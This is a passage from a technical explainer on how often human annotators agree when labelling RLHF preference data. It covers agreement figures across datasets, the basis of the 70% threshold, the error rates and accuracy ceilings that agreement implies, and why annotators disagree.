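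MultiPref's experts do not agree especially well either. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) finds that the two experts on an item give different labels 50.1% of the time. Jha doesn't state outright which answers count as different, but the count almost certainly ignores the strength of a preference, because the paper's rules for settling splits rank only three answers (A, B and tie) and Jha writes that such a rule is needed on roughly half the items. Given how often MultiPref's annotators chose each of the three answers, random labels would match about 36% of the time, so the experts' kappa is about 0.2. Many of the mismatches are probably between a tie and a preference for A or B, so two experts would give a reward model opposite labels much less than half the time.

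Experts also agree about 70% of the time on much longer pieces of work. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared documents and other work products without knowing whether a person or a model had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed 71% of the time. Experts who judged AI-written research reports for Lv and colleagues agreed 71.4% of the time. Expertise and time have not raised agreement above the level found among summary annotators, though they may well improve the judgements.

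Agreement can be lower when the subject is harder to judge. In *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognising emotions, three annotators compared two descriptions of the feelings shown in a video, with ties allowed. They reached consensus on 380 of 1,000 items. If consensus means that all three gave the same answer, pairs of annotators agreed on at most about 59% of items on average, unless the organisers also discarded unanimous ties. One of the competition's two training sets has 2,096 comparisons with a single annotator each.

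NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference reports higher agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.890 overall and 0.857 for its multilingual part, which covers 13 languages. But Wang and colleagues calculated these values after filtering out the answers and comparisons with the most disagreement, and such filtering creates agreement by itself. If five people each toss a coin, at least three of the coins must match, so keeping the three closest results always gives perfect agreement. The lower multilingual figure is weak evidence that people agree less in other languages, because a different company supplied those annotators and they chose "slightly better" more often, which reduces the variation in the labels and can lower kappa.

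The table gives the main figures. Chance-corrected values are kappas and assume balanced options, except for the experts on MultiPref and the values marked "reported". Where a study does not state how it handled ties, the conversion assumes there were none.

| Data | Options | Who was compared | Ties | Agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story continuations (OpenAI, 2019) | 4 | two annotators | no tie option | 38% | 0.17 |
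| Story continuations (OpenAI, 2019) | 4 | two researchers | no tie option | 62% | 0.49 |
| Reddit summaries (OpenAI, 2019) | 4 | two annotators | no tie option | 46% | 0.28 |
| Reddit summaries (OpenAI, 2019) | 4 | two researchers | no tie option | 61% | 0.48 |
| Reddit summaries (OpenAI, 2020) | 2 | two annotators | excluded | 72–73% | 0.44–0.46 |
| Reddit summaries, subset (OpenAI, 2020) | 2 | annotator and researcher | excluded | 77% | 0.54 |
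| Reddit summaries, subset (OpenAI, 2020) | 2 | two researchers | excluded | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | rankings of 4–9 | two training annotators | not stated | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | rankings of 4–9 | two held-out annotators | not stated | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | 2 | crowdworker and researcher | not stated | about 63% | 0.26 |
| HH-RLHF, relabelled (2025) | 2 or no preference | two students | counted | 59% | 0.40 (reported, weighted) |
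| MT-Bench, first part (2023) | 2 or tie | two judges | counted | 63% | 0.45 |
| MT-Bench, first part (2023) | 2 or tie | two judges | excluded | 81% | 0.62 |
| MultiPref (2024) | 5-point scale | any two annotators | counted | – | 0.268 (reported, weighted) |
| MultiPref (2024) | 2 or tie | two experts | counted | 49.9% | about 0.2 |
| HelpSteer2, unfiltered (NVIDIA, 2024) | from ratings | any two annotators | counted | – | 0.389 (reported, weighted) |
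| GDPval (OpenAI, 2025) | 2 or more | two experts | not stated | 71% | 0.42 |
| Research reports (2026) | 2 | two experts | no ties | 71.4% | 0.43 (reported) |

### Difficulty

The same people can agree much more often on some comparisons than on others. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, which were between a model's summary and one written by a person. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest, where both summaries came from the same RLHF-trained model and so were probably much alike. Developers who label new output from their own model as it improves are collecting the harder kind.

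Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Some of the earlier disagreement must therefore have been resolvable by discussion, for instance because one person had missed a mistake. However, people who talk before answering no longer judge independently, and they may give way to a confident colleague, so the 95% figure does not show how often two people working alone could agree.

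Annotators can be close to unanimous when comparisons are easy. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people decided which of two captions better fitted its image. They agreed 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85, which the paper attributes partly to the many comparisons in which one caption was far better than the other.

Annotators also seem less consistent when their preference is weak. In the small repeat-judgement study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called a response only slightly better preferred it again three days later in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%). In the other 46 comparisons, they made the same choice again 34 times (74%). With so few comparisons the gap could be chance, but the researchers left the slight preferences out of their tests because they thought them too unreliable.

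Jha found no such pattern in MultiPref. The majority labels of experts and crowdworkers differed on 48% of items when the two models were closely matched and 51% when they were far apart. A model's average quality may not predict how hard a particular pair is to judge, since a strong model can still give a weak answer. Jha's rule for settling split votes also determines many of these labels, which could hide a real effect.

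### Instructions

Clearer instructions probably increase agreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a benchmark of answers to questions about images, judged by experts paid $250 an hour. In early trials, some annotators marked answers down over points that the image could not settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the team rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, the share of comparisons without disagreement among three annotators rose from 63% to 75%.

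That rise is in a different measure from pairwise agreement, which the paper doesn't report for comparisons. Pairwise agreement can be calculated for the paper's yes-or-no question about whether an answer was correct. All three annotators agreed on 61% of those judgements before the change and 75% after it. Every other case must be a two-to-one split, so pairwise agreement rose from 74% to 83%. Practice over several rounds may account for part of the gain. The new instructions also narrowed the question, and annotators who once marked down small flaws may still care about them.

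The effect of instructions in HelpSteer2 is harder to determine because NVIDIA clarified its guidelines for awkward cases while it was also filtering out outlying answers. It also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and in the end excluded about half of all annotations.

### Interface and question format

Changing the interface can lower agreement, at least at first. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, worked with six trained annotators who had spent six months picking the best of five summaries. A new interface let them highlight a word wherever it appeared in the article and the summaries. All six said they found this useful, but one never used it. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items.

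The highlighting may not have caused the lower agreement, because the new interface also asked annotators to rank as many of the top summaries as they liked, which is a harder task, and the articles were different. The choice of annotators mattered at least as much. On the old interface, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.74 depending on which two people Gooding and colleagues compared.

Despite the popularity of comparisons, it is unclear whether people agree more when they compare responses than when they rate them one at a time. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students compare responses directly and rate them individually, then derived a preference from each student's two ratings. Exact agreement was 59% for direct comparisons and 54% for ratings, but the kappas were nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.38. A student's choices in the two formats matched only 60% of the time, barely more often than two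 different students agreed when comparing directly. Most of the comparisons that caused strong disagreement in one format did not do so in the other.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, does find an advantage for comparisons. Correlations between each expert's ranking and the group's ran from 0.78 to 0.92 when the rankings were derived from comparisons, and from 0.71 to 0.87 when they were derived from ratings. The experts used the rating scale very differently, with extreme scores making up 10% of one person's ratings and 81% of another's. Such habits matter less when each student's ratings are compared only with that student's own, as in Dsouza and Kovatchev's analysis, which may be why the two studies differ. Comparisons have a similar problem with ties, which experts chose between 0% and 26% of the time.

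Breaking a judgement into factual checks can remove nearly all disagreement. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on professional tasks, had experts mark each piece of work against a list of specific requirements, such as a computed value or a required field. Two experts gave the same pass or fail verdict 99.8% of the time, using the measure introduced by *GDPval*. The checks leave little room for opinion, but they miss anything not listed as a requirement, such as whether one report is better argued than another, which is often what a preference label is supposed to capture.

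## Why is agreement below about 70 percent a warning sign?

Low agreement is a warning sign because it means many single labels would have been different if someone else had judged the comparison. Under simple assumptions, about one label in five or six is wrong when agreement is 70%, and about one in four when it is 63%. The 70% line is a working convention. No experiment appears to have shown that reward models start to fail there, and the implied error rate rises smoothly as agreement falls past it.

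### Where the line comes from

The 70% guideline predates RLHF. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, calls agreement of 70% or more "a typical guideline found in the literature", but gives no source or reason for it. Stemler was writing about judges who score tests and essays. Once two judges agree often enough to show that they apply the rules alike, they can divide the remaining papers between them, with one score per paper. Single-labelled preference data relies on the same reasoning. Stemler still advises having both judges score about 30% of the items, in case they begin to apply the rules differently. OpenAI's summary annotators shared a smaller portion, 10–20% of each person's questions.

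For preference labels, explicit cut-offs come mostly from companies that sell annotation services or software. OpenTrain's *Sourcing RLHF preference data that works* treats a kappa below 0.4 as a sign of a faulty rubric (the written criteria for choosing). That kappa equals 70% agreement when choices are split evenly between two options. The guide recommends aiming for 0.6 on subjective tasks and 0.75 on more objective ones, or 80% and 87.5% agreement by the same conversion. Label Studio, an annotation platform, sets its warning threshold at about 0.6. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which would be above OpenTrain's minimum but below Label Studio's.

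Published agreement rates give a more practical reason for the 70% threshold. *DMoERM* (2024), a paper on reward-model design, puts the usual range at 60–75%, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites earlier figures of 73% and 76%. A team that measures 62% on ordinary two-way choices therefore has lower agreement than many documented projects, which is a good reason to investigate.

### What 70% implies about a single label

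Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each annotator finds it with probability p, and that annotators err independently. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

and, if annotators do better than chance,

p = [1 + √(2A − 1)] / 2

At 70% agreement p is 0.816, so about 18% of labels are wrong. The error rate is lower than the 30% disagreement rate because each disagreement involves one wrong label and one right one. In 100 comparisons with two labels each, the 30 disagreements contain 30 wrong labels. Both annotators make the same mistake on about 3.4 other comparisons, which adds nearly 7 wrong labels. The total is about 37 wrong labels out of 200.

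If Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers are equally accurate, their 63% agreement rate implies an accuracy p of 0.755, so about a quarter of labels are wrong. The error rate rises steadily as agreement falls, with no jump at 70%. A fall from 75% to 70% raises it by 3.7 points, and a fall from 70% to 65% raises it by 4.2. Each further drop of the same size adds more errors as agreement approaches 50%, where the labels carry no information.

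The average error rate differs only slightly when one annotator is more accurate than the other. If one is always right and the other is right 70% of the time, they agree on 70% of comparisons and their average error rate is 15%.

Differences in taste matter more, because they cast doubt on whether there is a right answer. Imagine that 82% of annotators always prefer short answers, as Maria did in the earlier example, and 18% always prefer long ones, as Tom did. Two annotators drawn at random will agree about 70% of the time, even though nobody has made a mistake. The formula then gives the size of the minority, but you can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether that figure is a minority or an error rate.

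### The limit on a reward model's measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it scores the response a person chose higher than the alternative. If each test comparison has only one label, even a perfect model will be marked wrong whenever the annotator held a minority view or made a mistake.

Let q be the probability that a randomly drawn annotator chooses the more popular response in a given comparison. A model that knows only the prompt and the responses can do no better than predict the popular response every time, which succeeds with probability q. Define the lead as d = 2q − 1, so a 60–40 split has a lead of 0.2. Averaging over all comparisons gives

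A = ½ + ½ × (average of d²)

best accuracy = ½ + ½ × (average of d)

Because d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the best accuracy is at least A. The average of d also cannot exceed the square root of the average of d². Together these give

A ≤ best accuracy ≤ [1 + √(2A − 1)] / 2

At 70% agreement, the limit lies between 70% and 82%. *Nearest neighbor pattern classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) proved an equivalent inequality for a program that copies the label of the most similar example it has seen. With unlimited data, the program is in effect copying a second annotator, so it errs as often as two annotators disagree.

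At 70% agreement, the limit on a model's expected accuracy reaches 82% if every comparison is equally hard and divides annotators 82 to 18. The limit falls to 70% if annotators are unanimous on 40% of comparisons and choose at random on the other 60%, because a model can expect to match only half of the random choices. If a model scores 75% and all comparisons are equally hard, it has picked the popular response about 90% of the time. In the second case, 75% is above the limit, so that score on a large test set would suggest a fault in the test.

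At 70% agreement, all comparisons may be equally hard, or annotators may be unanimous on some and effectively tossing a coin on the rest. Three labels per comparison cannot distinguish these cases, because annotators would split two to one on 45% of comparisons in both. Four labels can, because two-two ties would make up 13.5% of comparisons in the first case and 22.5% in the second.

The agreement rate is only the lower end of this range, although researchers often treat it as the ceiling for a model. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who followed the same underlying rule with some randomness. Each labelled half of 1,000 training items. On new items, the annotators matched each other with a kappa of 0.16, while the model trained on their labels matched them with a kappa of about 0.35.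 The model did better because, unlike the annotators, it always gave the likelier answer. For balanced options, the limit on the model's kappa runs from κ to √κ, where κ is the annotators' kappa. Here that is 0.16 to 0.40, so the model was close to the best possible. In further simulations, models that lacked information the annotators had used could fall below the annotators' agreement.

It is also easy to set the limit too high. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphics, five professional designers judged each pair of images. They were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and split three to two on 46.6%. Two designers therefore agreed 0.173 + 0.6 × 0.361 + 0.4 × 0.466 = 57.6% of the time on average, so the limit on agreement with single labels lies between 57.6% and 69.5%. Designers would split three to two on 45% of pairs if all pairs were equally hard, and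 on 53% if some pairs were always unanimous and the rest were coin tosses. The observed 46.6% is much closer to the figure for equally hard pairs, which suggests a limit not far below 69.5%.

*TASTE* instead reports that one designer agrees with the majority of the other four 74.1% of the time. But its formula divides the larger number of votes by five, which counts the designer's own vote. By that formula, five people tossing coins would score about 69%. Without the designer's own vote, and with half credit when the other four are tied, the figure is 60.2%. The small model that the paper trained on these preferences reached 61.1%, so it was probably about as accurate as a typical designer, although the paper places it 13 points behind.

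A team should also avoid estimating the limit from the labels it uses to score the model, because the estimate will partly fit the noise in those labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits the annotators of each item into two groups, one for estimating the limit and one for scoring. If a model beats the limit by more than the margin of error, the study's rule is to suspect leaked test labels, a mismatch in procedure or a bad estimate before crediting the model with superhuman performance. In preference data, a model can also beat the limit because the prompt reveals something about the person who wrote it and judged the responses, which makes that person's taste easier to predict than a random annotator's.

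### Stricter cut-offs from other fields

70% agreement is low by the standards that other fields use for kappa. The best-known scale, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 based on their own judgement, calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. For two evenly split options, 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40, just below "moderate". Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter, at 0.80 for reliable data and 0.667 for tentative conclusions. In the table, the error rates assume independent errors, and all the figures assume two evenly split options.

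| Agreement | Kappa | Wrong labels | Limit on measured accuracy | Conventional meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 28% | 60–72% | top of Landis and Koch's "slight" |
| 63% | 0.26 | 25% | 63–75% | "fair" |
| 70% | 0.40 | 18% | 70–82% | top of "fair" |
| 80% | 0.60 | 11% | 80–89% | top of "moderate" |
| 83% | 0.667 | 9% | 83–91% | Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions |
| 90% | 0.80 | 5% | 90–95% | Krippendorff's standard for reliable data |

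Almost no preference dataset would meet Krippendorff's standards, but he devised them for a different purpose. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.80 threshold to a remark he made in 1980 about content analysis, in which researchers classify texts by hand and then look for correlations between the categories. He observed that these correlations tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.80. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, and random errors in them partly cancel out. For that reason, Reidsma and Carletta consider the 0.80 rule irrelevant to machine learning. *Reliability in evaluator-based tests* (Beckler, Thumser and colleagues, 2018) proposes using simulations to set a threshold for each context, which would suit preference data better than a threshold borrowed from another field.

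### Where the 70% line misleads

An agreement percentage doesn't account for the number of options. Agreement of 70% corresponds to a kappa of 0.40 with two equally common options and 0.60 with four. Some analysts also count neighbouring answers on a scale as agreement. On a four-point scale, two people answering at random would then count as agreeing 62.5% of the time.

The 70% threshold also ignores difficulty. OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons and 80% of the easiest, so the same people could score above or below the threshold depending on which comparisons they were given. Replacing a third of the hard comparisons with easy ones would raise their agreement to about 70%, even though their judgement hadn't improved.

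Choosing comparisons for high agreement can leave out useful ones. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four reward models on 2,000 summary comparisons each, all drawn from OpenAI's data. The comparisons with the lowest agreement produced clearly the worst model, which supports taking low agreement seriously. However, a set with a range of agreement levels produced a more accurate model than the set with the highest agreement. The more accurate model's scores also correlated better with experts' ratings of relevance (0.74 against 0.51), but much worse with their ratings of factual consistency (0.35 against 0.75). The better set therefore depends partly on which quality a developer cares about.

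Developers have also trained useful models on data with agreement near or below 70%. InstructGPT's annotators agreed only slightly more than 70% of the time, and Anthropic trained assistants on HH-RLHF despite its 63% agreement. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that reward models can tolerate a fair number of randomly reversed labels.

High agreement can be more dangerous than low agreement when it comes from a shared mistake. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 comparisons, one response contains a confident falsehood that every annotator misses, so they all choose that response. On the other 80, each annotator is right 90% of the time and errs independently. Two annotators will agree on about 86% of all comparisons. The independent-error formula would give an error rate of 8%, but the true rate is 28%. Zhao (2026), in *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, a university lecture, recommends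 checking for shared biases that high agreement might mask. The annotators in OpenAI's 2019 study may have shared such a bias, since they strongly favoured summaries that copied whole sentences.

Reidsma and Carletta's simulations show how an ordinary test can miss such habits. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, then trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. When the mistakes were random, the network scored higher on the correct labels than on the corrupted ones, even at very low kappa. When the simulated annotators instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its score on the corrupted labels could then exceed its accuracy on the correct labels, even with a kappa above 0.80 where the true pattern was weak. The simulations used five labels, so their thresholds do not carry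 over to pairwise choices, but a reward model can learn a habit that annotators share in the same way.

### What to check when agreement is low

The measurement itself deserves the first look, because a small overlap set or the treatment of ties can move the figure by several points.

If the figure holds up, the team should break it down by type of prompt, by how similar the responses are and by pair of annotators. Artstein, a computational linguist, warns that overall coefficients can hide differences in difficulty and differences between annotators, and recommends using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject it. Stemler suggests reporting the lowest, median and highest agreement among all pairs of judges. If one pair agrees 55% of the time and the rest agree 75% of the time, that suggests a problem with a particular annotator, whereas agreement of 67% for every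 pair suggests a problem with the task or widespread differences in taste.

Asking annotators to judge the same comparison twice can separate label error from persistent disagreement, although *Consistency is Key* (2023) notes that researchers rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves. If annotators often contradict their own earlier answers, the team should look for fatigue, confusing instructions or pairs of responses that are similar in quality. If annotators are mostly consistent with themselves but still disagree with each other, more careful work will not remove the disagreement.

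Reading the disputed comparisons often reveals causes that no statistic can identify. Zhao's examples include the prompt "Tell me about Python", which could be about the language or the snake, and pairs in which both responses are so bad that the choice means little. A vague rubric is another commonly suspected cause. To test one remedy, *DMoERM* divided 200 pairs of responses into two groups. Three annotators judged one group directly, and for the other group they first scored five qualities, such as readability and logic. Overall agreement was higher in the second group. Because each group had only about 100 pairs, and the two groups contained different pairs, some of the gain could have come from which pairs were in each group.

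The team should also look for patterns in the disagreements by relating the disputed choices to a property of the responses, such as length. If Maria and Tom disagree on 120 comparisons and Tom chose the longer response in 90 of them, they value length differently. Without such a pattern, he would have chosen the longer response in about 60. Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether two annotators' labels are related on the items where they disagree, but this does not work with only two options, because each annotator's choice then determines the other's.

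*TASTE* proposes counting cycles when annotators have ranked three or more responses to a prompt. A cycle occurs when a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random rankings would have produced a cycle on about 21% of the paper's prompts, but the designers' rankings produced one on only 6–15%, depending on the quality they were judging. The paper concludes that the designers shared a weak common order and did not form factions. However, the test cannot rule out factions, because if five designers belong to two camps, each with its own consistent ranking, the larger camp wins every vote and no cycle can appear.

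OpenTrain's guide attributes a kappa below 0.4 to the rubric rather than the annotators, but any of these causes could produce a kappa that low. Training annotators until they agree is not always the right remedy either. Stemler cites a warning that forcing judges into consensus can make their scores less independent and threaten the validity of the results.

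## Why do annotators disagree?

Two annotators may choose different responses because one made a mistake, because they want different things from an answer, or because at least one had no preference but the interface required a choice. There is evidence for each explanation, but how much each contributes is largely unknown because few projects have asked annotators the questions that would distinguish between them.

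### Slips and hard comparisons

Even careful annotators disagree. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), raters compared machine translations with professional ones, and the researchers planted spam items to catch anyone who was not reading. Raters missed only 1 of 40 spam items when judging whole documents and 5 of 128 when judging single sentences, yet two raters gave the same answer only 45–55% of the time, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32. The paper gives two reasons: the machine translations were good enough to be hard to distinguish from the professional ones, and raters had no guidelines on what made a translation better.

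Even attentive annotators can make label errors, since they may waver on hard comparisons. In the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same response again in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). If each person has a usual answer to each comparison and departs from it at random, this rate implies that they do so 20% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A screening step had favoured pairs with substantial differences, so the result is not simply due to near-identical responses.

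The estimate is rough. Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a margin of ±11 points, but they came from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is larger. Some of the 24 changed answers may also have been changes to a tie rather than reversals, because participants could answer "about the same". Ties made up 18% of judgements in the whole study. If they were equally common in the repeat session, 13 or 14 of the changes were to a tie and only about 10 were reversals.

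Larger repeat tests of pairwise preferences are hard to find, and tests on other tasks give mixed results. *Consistency is Key* found that annotators contradicted their own earlier answers around 25% of the time across four language-labelling tasks. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were much more consistent. They rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original, whereas two different annotators were that close on only 78–84% of pairs. Each annotator therefore seems to have had a lasting personal standard of similarity. However, agreement within one point would be a lenient test for preference ratings, where a one-point change can reverse the choice.

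### Differences in taste and interpretation

*Diverging Preferences* gives the most detailed account of what annotators disagree about. The researchers read 100 randomly chosen disputed comparisons from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new examples from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently. A comparison can have several causes of disagreement, so the percentages for each dataset add up to about 160%, an average of 1.6 causes per comparison.

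| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity (how much detail to give) | 38% | 44% |
| Format (paragraphs, lists, headings) | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity (how much expertise to assume) | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
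| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one comparison, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response sets out the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. In another comparison, the user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database, and the two responses interpret the request in different but reasonable ways. One describes itself as robust and scalable, while the other displays a database prompt and waits for a command.

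The paper concludes from this coding that most disagreements result from individual preferences rather than annotator error. It reports that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence over 75% of the disagreements.

The table cannot support the claim about annotator error because it has no category for annotators' own mistakes. The 14% and 24% for errors refer to mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which one annotator may have missed or minded less than another. The coders inferred causes by reading the examples, so if a tired annotator picked the long answer by mistake while a colleague picked the short one, the coders would probably have attributed the disagreement to verbosity. It would help to know how often the responses differ in length when all the annotators agree. If they differ just as often, a difference in length is weak evidence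 about what caused a disagreement.

The selected examples also underrepresent indifference, because they exclude comparisons in which nobody had more than a slight preference. People are most likely to have had no real preference in those cases.

The percentages are imprecise. Nineteen of the twenty are even numbers, which suggests that they come from the 50 examples per dataset and not the 100. With 50 examples, the 44% for verbosity has a margin of ±14 points, and the difference between 14% and 24% for errors could easily be due to chance. The coders' agreement with each other was moderate. Kappa, which counted only exact matches between two coders' lists of causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave credit for partly matching lists, was 0.68 and 0.62. Only MultiPref's alpha meets the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for tentative conclusions.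 The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. Refusals account for many of MultiPref's disputes and almost none of HelpSteer2's.

Even so, the study shows that attentive people can have real reasons to disagree about many of the disputed pairs. In *DMoERM*, annotators agreed more often when they scored single qualities of a text than when they judged which text was better overall. This may be because people see the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. Other possible explanations are that narrow questions are easier or that the two groups of texts differed in difficulty.

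Annotators can also share the same values but interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can apply their reading consistently, so asking them again would not reveal the difference. The developer should fix this by rewriting the instructions, whereas if people wanted different things, the developer might give them different models.

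In other cases, both answers are correct. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. An annotator who prefers "1957" need not think "1963" is wrong. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) adopts the term "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the two views cannot both hold.

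### When there is no preference to report

An interface with only two buttons makes annotators choose even when they like both responses equally. Dsouza and Kovatchev's relabelling of HH-RLHF gives a rough idea of how much disagreement this could cause. In every 100 comparisons, their two students preferred opposite responses in 19, and at least one student had no preference in another 31. If the undecided students had been forced to choose and chose at random, those 31 comparisons would have added 15 or 16 disagreements, nearly half of the total. Agreement would then have been about 65%, close to the 63% that Anthropic reported between crowdworkers and researchers. The added disagreement is probably an upper estimate, since some of the undecided students would have leaned slightly towards one response when pressed.

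Chua and colleagues removed the forced choice. Twenty Malaysian participants marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence of several coexisting consensuses, which picking a single winner would hide. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would give about 80% of prompts two or more majority-approved responses. The 79% therefore shows that people often accept more than one answer, but not that they agree on which ones. Someone who accepts two responses may still prefer one of them.

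Ghafouri and colleagues take the argument further, and doubt that many labels express preferences at all. They borrow the ideas of non-attitudes and constructed preferences from the behavioural sciences. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. A constructed preference is one that a person assembles on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A classic sign is that people choose A over B directly but give B the higher rating. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study showed something similar, since their direct choices matched their own ratings only 60% of the time.

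Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one annotator had scored an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion or careless reading, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

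These percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. The classification also depends heavily on the content being rated. The researchers judged that nobody could plausibly hold a preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but inconsistency caused by careless clicking would look the same. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and that it varies with content and wording. This suggests that carelessness isn't the whole explanation, though people can pass an attention check and still pay little attention to a greeting.

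Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One pair asked how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. The average scores for the two versions were almost equal, at 48 and 49, but 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, some up and some down, which is good evidence of unstable judgements. A pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems is weaker evidence. The average fell from 80 to 65, so many annotators may have found the second request less dangerous.

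Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. Here they measured inconsistency without repeat questions, by comparing how much a person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied within random sets of that person's scores. By this measure, an annotator who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme can look less consistent than one who rates them all as very harmful. That may be partly why the "consistent" half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

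The details of the filtering weaken the result further. In the simulation in the paper's appendix, the researchers drew five annotators at a time for each prompt. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 labels, while drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Labels based on five people evidently depend on which five are chosen, whether or not inconsistent annotators are to blame. All the PRISM and PluriHarms evidence also consists of ratings rather than pairwise choices, and a person whose scores drift by 20 points may still reliably pick the better of two responses seen side by side.

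In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifty people recruited online choose between pairs of AI responses, then justify each choice on a separate page. On a fifth of the trials, this page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of 200 such trials. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

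Wu concludes that context shapes the preferences that reach a reward model. The experiment shows that people remember little about their choices and readily defend ones they didn't make. It doesn't show that they would choose differently if they saw both responses again, because the justification page displayed only one. Nine participants also noticed that their choice had been swapped but didn't object during the task, and described the swap only afterwards.

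### Why one label per person cannot separate the causes

Gooding and Mansoor describe a pair of summaries that split annotators evenly, with 11 choosing each. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that nobody can tell from such votes alone what kind of disagreement they reflect, however many people vote.

Their argument starts by coding a choice of response A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Each annotator has a lean, m, which is the average of the answers they would give if asked many times. Someone who always picks A has a lean of 1, someone who always picks B has a lean of −1, and someone who picks A 90% of the time has a lean of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Three quantities then describe a comparison:

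- μ, the average lean across annotators
- τ, the variance of the leans, which measures persistent disagreement
- α, the share of answers for which the annotator has no preference

If an annotator without a preference has to choose, the model assumes they toss a fair coin. The probability that a randomly drawn annotator chooses A is then

P(A) = (1 + μ) / 2

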